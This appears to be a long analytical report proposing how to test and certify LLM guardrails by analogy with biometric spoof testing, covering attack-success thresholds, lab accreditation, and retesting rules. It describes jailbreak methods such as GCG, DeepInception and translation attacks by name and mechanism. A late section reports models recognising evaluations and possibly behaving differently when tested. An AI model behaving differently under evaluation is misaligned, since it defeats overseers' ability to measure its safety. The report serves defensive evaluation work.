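A 7% limit makes some sense for a phone. The attacker needs the phone and a copy of the owner's fingerprint, gets only a few tries, and gains access to just that phone. Someone attacking a chatbot may have thousands of tries, and can share any usable weapon instructions with anyone.

At least one AI developer has used a similar percentage mark. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) set a misuse threshold of an answer rate below 5% on restricted queries, according to a critical commentary, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The commentary objects that xAI did not specify whether this included jailbreaks. This matters because a 5% answer rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence about attacks, while 5% on the worst species of jailbreak would be a stricter mark than FIDO's. xAI (2026) has since issued a newer framework.

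Cunningham and colleagues measure protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differently. Their testers look for universal jailbreaks and try each candidate on eight target questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older design and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one, or about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries. Most of the queries were part of the search for an attack, so these figures are not attack success rates.

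The newer design appears to be about twice as robust, but the counts are small. Even if both designs were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, there would be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities came from the newer one. For a later design, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A result of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who searched and for how long.

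For catastrophic harms, a percentage pass mark low enough to be safe is too low to test. Suppose attackers will make 1,000 independent tries, and the operator accepts at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate per try must then be no more than about 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take 300,000 independent attacks of each species without a success.

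The following marks are a proposal that varies with the harm one successful answer could do.

| Harm from one success | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Abusive messages | ASR of the worst species below 7% on the first try |
| Serious | A ready-to-use fraud scheme | ASR of the worst species below 1% after 10 tries per request |
| Catastrophic | Substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction | No confirmed success within a stated budget of expert hours, queries and computing |

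The operator should choose the row according to what a successful answer would add to information that is already easy to find. Meeting the mark for serious harm takes about 300 independent requests, each tried 10 times without a success. Some subjects may not offer that many distinct requests.

A pass mark of zero successes, as in iBeta's Level 1, makes the verdict depend heavily on the testers' skill and luck. Even 1,000 tries can miss an attack that works once in 1,000 on average. Vendors would also have a reason to hire a weak team, so the certifier should set the budget and the team's qualifications. The report of a failed test should still include how long the first success took.

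The pass marks could also vary with the effort an attack takes. FIDO applies the same limit to its easier and harder fakes, but far more people can carry out a low-effort jailbreak than a high-effort one, which is a good reason to set a stricter limit for low-effort species. An operator can also use a stricter threshold for dangerous subjects alone. This would barely change the overall FPR, but it would more often block the few legitimate users who ask about those subjects.

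## Accrediting test laboratories and checking that they agree

A test with a generous budget can still mislead if the laboratory is inexperienced or financially dependent on the vendor. The biometrics field reduces this risk by dividing the work among several organisations and accrediting the laboratories. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent, but two accredited laboratories can still measure different error rates on the same product.

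### Who does what

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define the terms and methods. An accreditor checks that a laboratory can apply them, and the laboratory tests the product. A scheme owner sets the pass marks and issues certificates. The vendor hires the laboratory and submits the product, and the buyer relies on the result.

One organisation can have several of these roles. The FIDO Alliance writes test requirements, accredits laboratories and certifies products. It is also an industry body, and its certification policy allows members to apply for certificates (FIDO Alliance, 2024). Its biometric secretariat, a group of staff experts, therefore reviews both applications and reports separately from the companies involved.

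A laboratory can also have several accreditations. iBeta's *Independent Biometrics Testing & Certifications* lists recognition by the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard, Android and NVLAP, the US National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program run by NIST. According to a footnote, iBeta's FIDO work and its certification of biometric systems under US drug-enforcement rules fall outside the scope of its NVLAP accreditation. Readers therefore need to know who accredited a laboratory and for which tests, not just that it is accredited.

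### How a laboratory gets FIDO accreditation

FIDO starts from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. The standard covers requirements that apply to any laboratory, such as documented procedures, qualified staff and secure storage. A laboratory can prove compliance through its national accreditation body.

Laboratories in unrelated fields, such as drinking water testing, can also meet ISO/IEC 17025, so FIDO asks for separate proof of biometric skill. According to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories*, NVLAP accreditation for biometric testing is sufficient. A Common Criteria licence counts only if the laboratory has also evaluated a product against one of three biometric security profiles, or has used the Common Criteria fingerprint guidance or the BEAT method. FIDO explains that Common Criteria is too generic for the licence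 alone to show biometric competence. A laboratory with neither qualification can present evidence of its biometric skill directly to FIDO.

The accreditation policy of the FIDO Alliance (2019) also requires two years' experience of testing with live subjects, ideally at least 123 different people, and some experience with fakes. The process then has four main steps:

1. The laboratory applies to test particular biometric types, such as fingerprints or faces, at one site. It describes its staff, equipment and security, and states what share of its revenue comes from each of its ten largest vendor customers.
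2. The secretariat reviews the application, and the laboratory signs an evaluation agreement.
3. The testers attend training and take an exam on FIDO's specifications, test procedures and policies.
4. The laboratory pays its fees and receives a certificate that is valid for three years.

| Fee | FIDO member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accreditation | $11,500 | $15,000 |
| Each year without a renewal | $3,800 | $5,000 |
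| Renewal every three years | $11,500 | $15,000 |

A non-member laboratory therefore pays $25,000 for its first three years. During that time, it must be able to test against any new version of the requirements within 90 days of the version's release. FIDO can revoke the accreditation of a laboratory that has not tested a FIDO product for three years.

The exam tests knowledge of the rules, so a tester could pass it without being good at making fakes. A practical exam would be more useful for guardrails. For example, candidates could attack a filter whose weaknesses the examiner already knows. Three years between renewals is also too long, because attacks on guardrails change much faster than fingerprint casting does. Yearly renewal would be a reasonable starting point.

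### What the secretariat approves and what the vendor may attest

The FIDO secretariat approves the vendor's application, the test plan, the choice of fakes and the final report. Before full testing begins, the laboratory should run a short trial with at least one genuine transaction and one attack to check that the product works with the laboratory's equipment. The laboratory, the vendor and FIDO must also agree that there is no obvious obstacle to certification.

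The laboratory gives its report to the vendor first and then to FIDO. Only the vendor may show it to anyone else. The laboratory keeps the log of every interaction, although FIDO can ask to see it. Buyers can see the certificate, which gives the product version, the test environment, the level achieved and the IAPAR limit for that level. It doesn't list the error rate for each species, so a buyer may know that every species stayed within 7% but not which one came closest to the limit.

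The report must also list how many people filled each test role and how much experience each had with presentation attacks. Guardrail reports should include the same information, because failure to find a working attack is much weaker evidence when the testers are newcomers than when they are specialists.

Vendors may attest to some results themselves. At FIDO's levels that require only 25 test subjects, the laboratory checks that the false accept rate is below 1%, and the vendor must attest from its own tests that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows the rules and that the laboratory's own results are consistent with the claim. Under FIDO's policy, self-attested results are checklist items that need no comprehensive analysis.

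A test with 25 subjects can do little to confirm such a low rate. FIDO counts 300 pairs of subjects. If the true false accept rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times what the vendor attested, 300 independent comparisons would still have a 74% chance of producing no false accepts.

FIDO requires an accredited laboratory to measure a product's resistance to fakes and does not accept the vendor's own attestation. A guardrail scheme could similarly have the laboratory measure the attack success rate (ASR), while the operator attests the false positive rate (FPR) on its live traffic, which an outside laboratory usually cannot see. The laboratory should also run its own smaller set of legitimate requests, because the operator has an interest in reporting a low FPR.

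### When official rules require a test

Some rules make testing a condition of using biometrics. FIDO requires authenticators that use biometrics to have a certified biometric component at security Level 3 and above, but makes this optional at the two lowest levels.

The main US reference for identity checks is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set technical requirements at three levels of assurance. A comment published by NIST (2020) quotes a clause from an earlier version recommending that systems use PAD and resist at least 90% of attacks of each species. Any testing had to follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. A 2024 draft made PAD compulsory when a service collects biometrics remotely, but set a looser limit, an IAPAR below 15%. Both texts predate the final guidelines of July 2025, so neither is a reliable guide to the current limit.

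FaceTec, which sells face-liveness software, objected that the draft did not require compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3. The criticism is fair despite FaceTec's commercial interest, because if a rule sets a limit without a test method, a vendor can meet it by testing against weak fakes. A law that required guardrails to keep the attack success rate below some percentage would have the same problem unless it also specified who chooses the attacks and how many tries each one gets.

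Another organisation, such as the Kantara Initiative, can then assess the complete service and certify it against the NIST guidelines. Kantara has issued criteria for the latest version of the guidelines, which adds requirements on detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### Why two competent laboratories can disagree

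ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may not reproduce a PAD error rate, partly because the tester's experience, knowledge and resources can change the result.

The Biometrics Security iTC, the technical community that publishes the Common Criteria toolbox of fakes, gave a more specific reason in its comments on an earlier NIST draft. ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires a laboratory to report how it made its fakes, but does not specify the materials or tools. A crude fake may fail an ordinary image-quality check before it reaches the PAD mechanism, and the laboratory would then record a successful defence without having tested that mechanism. The community therefore publishes recipes for making fakes. It also recommends leaving the tests to evaluation laboratories, because people without biometric expertise may find the results hard to judge.

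Chance also makes laboratories disagree. Suppose a product's true IAPAR is 7% on one species and close to zero on the rest. It has about a 52% chance of passing under FIDO's limit of 10 errors in 150 attacks. Two equally skilled laboratories would therefore reach opposite verdicts about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48).

FIDO reduces these differences by having one secretariat approve every laboratory's species. It also requires each accredited laboratory to accept the others' results "without any further investigation". Vendors therefore don't have to repeat tests, but they can pick the laboratory they expect to be most lenient.

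The FIDO policy allows the Alliance to order a proficiency assessment of a laboratory at any time. The assessment follows the renewal process, which reviews the laboratory's application and tests its staff's knowledge. It can reveal poor procedures, but it does not compare the laboratory's measurements with those of other laboratories. Such a comparison would require several laboratories to test the same product.

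### When attack success rates can be compared

No two gelatine casts are identical, but guardrail testers can all send the same prompts, which removes one cause of disagreement. Two studies show that attack success rates can still differ greatly because of how testers collect and grade the answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. The difference between 65% survival on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one means little if researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Similarly, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. Testers therefore have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they are interested in, and the attacker's access and resources.

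The main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control randomness in the model's answers, had an attack success rate of 89%. GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to the prompt, had a rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation got 392 answers to each request and counted the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got only one answer. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent answers was harmful. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

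Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a prompt succeeds without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, and recorded at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best had an attack success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts were harmless, so the 83% is not a good estimate of real danger. Still, the result shows that testers should run the plain requests as many times as the attacks before crediting a jailbreak method.

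*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compares eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of grading the answers: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and an LLM following written criteria. The table gives the average ASR across the three models for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | LLM judge |
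|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely supported languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

A laboratory using either of the first two methods would report translation as the worst species. One using the LLM judge would report persuasion as the worst and translation as the least successful of all eight attacks. In a check of 50 answers to translated requests, 31 had only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal phrase but did not help with the request either.

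The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of answers allowed per request changed. On one of the models, an attack that rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception had one. When each could use at most five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

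The study shows that two equally skilled teams could report results more than 90 points apart for the same attack. It cannot show how far two real guardrail laboratories would disagree, because it tested small models without separate guardrails, did not repeat the full experiment, and did not validate its LLM judge in this setting.

Much of this disagreement is easier to fix than disagreement between biometric laboratories, because laboratories can share the prompts, the settings, the number of tries and the judge, none of which depends on the tester's manual skill. They can also save every answer so that another laboratory can grade it later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

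Two laboratories can agree on a wrong result. If both looked only for refusal phrases, for example, they could both wrongly report about 96% for the translation attack. A shared judge therefore still has to be checked against human labels.

### Who could fill the roles for guardrails

The last column of this table is a proposal.

| Role | Biometrics | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO and IEC | ISO and IEC, with MLCommons supplying an early common method |
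| Accreditor | NVLAP and the FIDO Alliance | NVLAP or another national accreditation body |
| Laboratory | iBeta, BixeLab | Private testing firms and government AI institutes |
| Scheme owner | FIDO Alliance | MLCommons or a public regulator |
| Vendor | Makers of biometric products | Developers of filters and providers of hosted models |
| Buyer | Device makers and identity services | Companies that run chat services |

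The UK AI Security Institute already has experience searching for universal jailbreaks, which is the most difficult part of the work. It could test the safeguards meant to prevent the most serious harms, or help define what a competent team should be able to find. Testing every commercial filter would probably be a poor use of its experts' time.

MLCommons is closer to being a scheme owner. Its draft jailbreak test already grades every system the same way, which addresses part of the problem with judges. Like the FIDO Alliance, it is an industry consortium, so it would need staff who can fail a member's product. NSS Labs could be a test laboratory, although some of the companies that supported its white paper on guardrail testing sell AI security products.

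A company can earn some existing AI certifications without anyone measuring how many attacks its filter stops. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The EU's AI Act provides for outside conformity assessment of some high-risk systems, but a filter on a general chat service does not count as high-risk just because it blocks harmful prompts.

An accreditor could apply ISO/IEC 17025 to a guardrail laboratory almost unchanged, but someone would have to decide what counts as evidence of specialist skill. FIDO's caution about Common Criteria licences applies here because a firm that tests networks well may know little about jailbreaks. The evidence might include two years of experience attacking language models, a record of confirmed findings, and staff who can write attacks in every language the laboratory offers to test.

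### Conflicts of interest

Vendors choose and hire the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers. FIDO requires laboratories to disclose how much they depend on their largest customers, but its policy sets no maximum. A laboratory may not belong to a vendor without FIDO's agreement. It may not evaluate a product it helped design, but it may help a vendor find faults in a product before the official test.

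That exception would be risky for guardrails, because the vendor could train its filter on the attacks from the preliminary session. The official test should use new attacks and, if possible, different testers.

Vendors can also keep commissioning tests until a product passes. In the earlier calculation, a product with a true IAPAR of 10% on one species had an 11% chance of passing that species. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass would be 44%. A guardrail scheme could prevent this by requiring vendors to register each official test before it starts and publishing the number of attempts next to the final result. The scheme owner could also assign the laboratory, so that laboratories would not compete by being lenient.

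### Hosted models and dangerous answers

A hosted model is hard to freeze, which also makes it harder to compare laboratories. If one laboratory tests the service in March and another in April, the provider may have used the first laboratory's attacks to improve the filter before the second test. The laboratories should test in the same week or use a dedicated copy that the provider agrees not to change.

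Test material also needs protection. FIDO requires locked storage, restricted work areas and encrypted reports, and laboratories keep test records for three years. A leak of fakes or biometric data mainly threatens the privacy of the people they came from, but a guardrail laboratory may hold working jailbreaks and detailed answers about weapons, which could harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

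A few changes to FIDO's rules would reduce the danger:

- The laboratory runs its judge on its own machines, because sending harmful answers to an outside LLM service would create another copy.
- Only the people who grade a subject can read the answers about it.
- Published reports give the class of attack, its cost and its success rate, but not the prompt.
- For the most dangerous subjects, the laboratory deletes the full answers once the time for disputing the result has passed, and keeps the scores and file checksums.

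Nobody can regrade answers once they are deleted, so a second expert should check them first. For less dangerous subjects, being able to regrade the answers probably justifies keeping them for FIDO's three-year period.

FIDO laboratories must also try to tell FIDO and the vendor about any security vulnerability within 48 hours of finding it. Guardrail laboratories should follow the same rule when they find a jailbreak that works for many requests. In a comparison between laboratories, they would tell the organiser too, and the provider could not change the copy under test until every laboratory had finished.

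### A proficiency test with one frozen guardrail

In a proficiency test, several laboratories measure the same item and an organiser compares their results. The following design for guardrails is a proposal. The organiser takes an open filter and an open model, trains a private variant of the filter so that nobody can practise on it, and sends identical copies to five laboratories, with the threshold, system prompt and policy fixed. The laboratories do not share results until all have finished.

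| Stage | What the laboratories share | Main cause of any differences |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 400 stored answers | The judges |
| Fixed attacks | 1,000 prompts and all settings | Errors in the setup, and randomness in the model's answers |
| Written methods | 200 harmful requests and descriptions of six attack methods | How each laboratory builds the attacks |
| Open search | The harmful requests and a budget of hours, queries and computing | Skill and ideas |

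In the grading stage, the organiser compares each laboratory's verdicts with labels from an expert panel and reports missed successes and false successes separately for each attack method.

The fixed attacks should produce nearly identical pass guardrail rates (PGRs) across laboratories, because an ordinary classifier gives the same prompt the same score. If one laboratory reports 12% and another 15% on the same 1,000 prompts, one of them has probably set the test up incorrectly. Attack success rates can vary a little more, because the model's answers are partly random.

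Suppose the laboratories produce these results for one of the written methods:

| Laboratory | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| B | 22 of 200 | 11% |
| C | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| D | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| E | 46 of 200 | 23% |

Laboratories A to D succeeded on 84 of 800 attempts, or 10.5%. The standard error of the difference between E and the other four, if all had the same true rate, would be:

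√(0.105 × 0.895 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

E's result is 12.5 points higher, or about five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but every laboratory used the same requests, so chance differences would probably be even smaller than it suggests.

E may differ from the other laboratories because it is better at attacking, whereas a laboratory that disagrees with all the others when measuring lead in water has usually made a mistake. The organiser should first have the expert panel grade E's 46 successes. If most are real, E shares its prompts with the other laboratories, which try to reproduce the results. If they can, the figure of about 10% understated the risk, and A to D need more training or a clearer description of the method. If the panel rejects most of E's successes, the problem is E's judge.

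For the open search, the organiser could plant a weakness, for example by making the filter ignore one language. A laboratory that fails to find it within the budget has shown a gap in its search, even if its other numbers match everyone else's. The organiser should plant several weaknesses, because a good team can miss one by bad luck, and should change them each year.

The first two stages need little more than computer time and some expert labelling, so laboratories could repeat them whenever they change their judge or software. The open search takes much more staff time, so it would fit better with a yearly renewal. A laboratory with poor results would stop issuing official reports until it had found the cause and passed a new round, much as FIDO suspends a laboratory that fails a proficiency assessment.

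## Judging what a certificate is worth after the test

Even when several laboratories agree on a product's error rates, those rates describe particular attacks on one version of the product. A buyer also needs to know how the product will handle attacks that nobody has tried on it. Biometrics researchers have studied this by testing detectors on fakes and sensors that were not in the training data.

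### How biometric detectors cope with new fakes and sensors

LivDet, a competition in detecting fake fingerprints, has run every two years since 2009. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) reports that the first three editions used much the same materials for the fakes, so entrants could tune their software to them. The organisers added unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015, and since 2017 the training and test materials have differed. *LivDet2023* (2023) describes an edition in which entrants received only genuine fingerprints.

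In 2021 the organisers also changed how they made the moulds. They gave entrants fakes cast from moulds that volunteers had helped to make, but half of the test fakes came from ScreenSpoof, a method that starts from a photograph of a fingerprint left on a phone screen (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021, *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*). For four of the ten systems, the table shows the share of fakes that each passed as genuine. Each column covers 2,460 fakes.

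| System | Green Bit scanner, familiar method | Green Bit scanner, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog scanner, familiar method | Dermalog scanner, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LivDet21CanC1 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 59.1% |
| LivDet21DanC1 | 25.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| JLWLivDetW | 8.2% | 54.4% | 2.8% | 40.2% |
| ALD_A | 23.3% | 81.0% | 3.3% | 77.1% |

All four systems wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of genuine fingerprints on either scanner. On the Dermalog scanner, all four did well against the familiar method but badly against the new one, ScreenSpoof. On the Green Bit scanner, two systems did better against ScreenSpoof than against the familiar method, so a new method isn't always harder to detect. A buyer could not have predicted these differences from the results on familiar fakes.

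The problem persisted four years later. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) supplied no training data and let entrants choose their own. One system accepted 6% to 7% of conventional fakes as genuine, but 46% to 49% of ScreenSpoof fakes. Its developer had trained it partly on data from the 2021 competition, so its training data may have included ScreenSpoof fakes.

New sensors can cause the opposite failure. Another 2025 entry, which worked on phone photographs of fingers, was at least 95% accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung phone. On a Huawei phone missing from its training data, it passed only 0.1% of fakes, a nearly perfect result if a test counts only successful attacks, but it also rejected 93% of genuine fingers.

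#### Face detectors

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) trained detectors on one of four public face datasets and tested them on the other three. They fixed each threshold beforehand and averaged the error rates for attacks and genuine users, so guessing would give about 50%. The best detector had an error rate of 1.6% on the dataset it was trained on and 32.0% on the others. For DeepPixBiS, a specialised detector, the figures were 3.4% and 43.1%.

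Lorenz and colleagues attribute part of this gap to training on a single collection. A commercial product with more varied training data would probably lose less accuracy. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes a detector that does much better on unfamiliar attacks. The detector was tested on each type of attack after training only on the others. The average error was 3.36%, but it ranged from 0.19% for silicone masks to 12.49% for attacks meant to hide a person's identity.

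NIST ran the largest of these tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports how 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers performed on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 honest presentations. The developers never received the images, although every type of attack was publicly documented.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine images, the best algorithms missed none of the printed photos, replayed photos or flexible silicone masks. When people used one undisclosed type of attack to impersonate someone else, the best algorithm missed 13%. When they used it to avoid recognition, the best algorithm missed 62%.

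Error rates also rose for every algorithm when NIST zoomed in on the photo attacks so that the edge of the picture and the attacker's hands were out of view. The algorithms had probably relied partly on those clues. An attacker could remove them just by holding the photo closer to the camera.

Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concludes that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most spoof attempts. That is fair for the best algorithms and the common attacks, but a buyer usually has just one algorithm. NIST picked the best result for each attack type from 82 algorithms, and the top algorithm often differed from one attack type to another.

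These studies show that a low error rate on one set of fakes is weak evidence of the error rate on a different set. They mostly tested prototypes and research systems, so they can't show how often certified products fail in use.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

An injection attack replaces the sample captured by the sensor with another before the software analyses it. For example, someone opening a bank account from home might submit a deepfake of the victim through a virtual webcam, a program that makes a video file look like camera input. The attack falls outside ISO/IEC 30107-3 because nobody holds anything in front of a real camera.

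ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of a separate standard, 25456, makes this division explicit. The 30107 series covers only the sensor, one of nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, while the draft covers the data flow just after the sensor.

Better presentation attack detection (PAD) may encourage injection. According to Biometric Update, Kévin Carta, who directs the test laboratory CLR Labs, said that good liveness software easily recognises a video shown on a screen, which motivates attackers to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because an attacker who can feed data into a system can send one video after another without making physical fakes.

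CEN, the European standards body, published the first test method, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in 2024. It was still the only such specification in operation in mid-2026, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires injection testing.

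The ISO/IEC draft builds on the CEN method. It defines an attack type as a combination of how the attacker gets data into the system and the false sample they put in. A set of deepfakes made with the same software is one species of false sample. A laboratory therefore has to consider, for example, the same deepfakes fed through a virtual webcam and through a modified phone.

iBeta began offering tests against the CEN method in 2026. In a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), its staff explain that each attack gets points for factors such as time and expertise. Level 2 covers attacks up to about 39 points, including virtual webcams, and Level 3 covers attacks up to about 49 points, including changes to a phone's operating system. iBeta does not mind which part of the product stops the attack. Its staff expect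 the ISO/IEC standard in 2027, and ISO/IEC have also started work on a test standard for deepfake detection.

### Do PAD certificates give a false sense of security?

The liveness vendor FaceTec argues that the 2017 standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 became obsolete within a few years, so tests against it create "a false sense of security". FaceTec has a commercial interest in this argument because it promotes its own 3D liveness checks and a $600,000 reward programme for successful attacks. It has also passed PAD tests at iBeta and BixeLab, according to Biometric Update's *Outdated biometric liveness tests create ‘false sense of security,’ FaceTec argues*.

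The complaint is right about scope. A bank that treats a PAD certificate as proof that its remote identity checks are safe has overlooked injection attacks. But the test for masks and photos is still useful, because attackers can still use them. iBeta's staff recommend doing both tests, although iBeta sells both and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

The standard is also less dated than FaceTec suggests. ISO/IEC revised it in 2023, and laboratories and certification schemes choose the attacks, so they can add new fakes without waiting for another edition.

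FaceTec offers its reward programme as better evidence, with more than 150,000 failed attacks over two years. That total gives little information about the attackers' skill or how many different methods they used. If most of them held up photos, the programme would be weaker evidence than a small laboratory test with good masks.

### How guardrails cope with new attack data

Guardrail researchers have found similar drops in accuracy. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. The area under the curve was 0.997 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when they came from datasets held out of training.

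The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The classifier therefore ranked about 3 in 1,000 pairs wrongly in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. Most developers split their data the first way, but the second way better imitates a new attack.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

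These accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones. But the different mix doesn't explain the drop, because the study's overall results imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

The labels are a bigger concern. Many of the new prompts had a business or research setting, and one example asks which security measures protect against social engineering. Many policies would allow that question, so the guardrail may have been right to allow some of the prompts counted as missed attacks. The true drop is probably smaller than the study suggests.

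Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. That measure would favor filters that perform poorly on both familiar and new prompts. One of the face detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested had a gap of only 2 points because it did little better than guessing on its own training collection. Buyers should look at error rates on new attacks rather than the size of the drop.

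#### When test prompts leak into training

A guardrail can also score well because its developer trained it on the test prompts, perhaps unknowingly. Public prompt collections often copy from each other, so removing a test set by name from the training data may not remove all its prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts from another collection. The paper calls this evidence of memorisation. Another likely explanation is that ProtectAI built the detector for prompt injection, while the second collection consists of harmful requests. The detector also caught no harmful requests in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

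Leakage does not always change the result much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a check of its own tests, which found that one category of attack had leaked into the filter's training data. The filter caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Excluding the category lowered the overall share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 78.4%. Part of this drop may be due to the changed mix of attacks rather than to leakage.

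On another test, the filter caught 99.9% of attacks with or without the leaked prompts. The developers still advise against treating that figure as independent evidence, because the model's training data included part of the test set. This kind of audit is worth copying, but an outside laboratory can do it only if the vendor discloses the training data. Otherwise the safest approach is to write new prompts after the vendor has frozen the product.

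### Routes around the tested filter

The closest guardrail counterpart to an injection attack is a route that avoids the filter. If the model's weights are public, anyone can download the model and run it without the guardrail, or retrain it to refuse less often. A certificate for a hosted service therefore can't show how hard it is to get harmful answers from the same model elsewhere.

Operators can also weaken a filter by accident. Young cites research in which further training on ordinary tasks weakened safety behaviour, especially when the new data resembled the original safety data. A company that adapts a certified filter to its own customers has a different filter from the one that was certified, even if it only meant to reduce false positives.

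Young's tests also revealed an unusual failure in two guardrails, which answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Users don't normally see a filter's output, so the damage depends on what the service does when it receives no verdict. If it lets the prompt through, each of these responses is a missed attack.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect signs that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour even if its developer did not program it to, whereas a fingerprint reader behaves differently in a laboratory only if somebody programs it to.

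Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic took this as a sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

A drop in how often models mention being tested is not necessarily good news. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of the test, or its awareness might be harder to see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

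These figures come from tests of how models behave, not from jailbreak tests, so the effect on a guardrail's results is unknown. An ordinary input classifier is unlikely to be affected, because it only scores the text. The attack success rate (ASR) is more likely to be affected, because the model behind the filter might refuse more often when a prompt looks like part of a test. The service would then be less safe in use than in the test.

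A laboratory could check for this by sending each attack both alone in a new conversation and after a realistic system prompt and several ordinary messages. If 4% succeed in the first setting and 11% in the second, the laboratory should report the 11%, because that figure would be closer to real use. The difference would not prove that the model had recognised the test, since a longer conversation can itself make an attack more effective.

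### Which changes should void a result

The FIDO Alliance lets vendors change a certified product without further approval if they described the change in the allowed integration document. For other changes, the December 2021 version of its policy requires either a new certification or a delta certification, a shorter review that updates the existing certificate.

| Product change | FIDO's requirement |
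|---|---|
| Minor hardware change with no effect on biometric performance | Delta: the laboratory reviews the vendor's justification and test data |
| Major hardware change, or any that affects performance | New certification |
| Minor software change with no effect on matching | Delta: the vendor justifies the change in writing |
| Major software change that affects matching, with the same sensor | Delta: the laboratory retests with stored data |
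| Any software change with a different sensor | New certification |

The software rows refer only to matching, so it is unclear what happens when a vendor changes only the PAD software. A guardrail scheme should explicitly cover changes to the filter, because the filter is the part that changes most often.

FIDO allows a retest with stored data only if the vendor has not received that data. Under the same rule, a laboratory testing guardrails could not reuse prompts it had already sent to a vendor's hosted service, so it would need a reserve of unused prompts for each retest.

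The following rules for guardrails are a proposal.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
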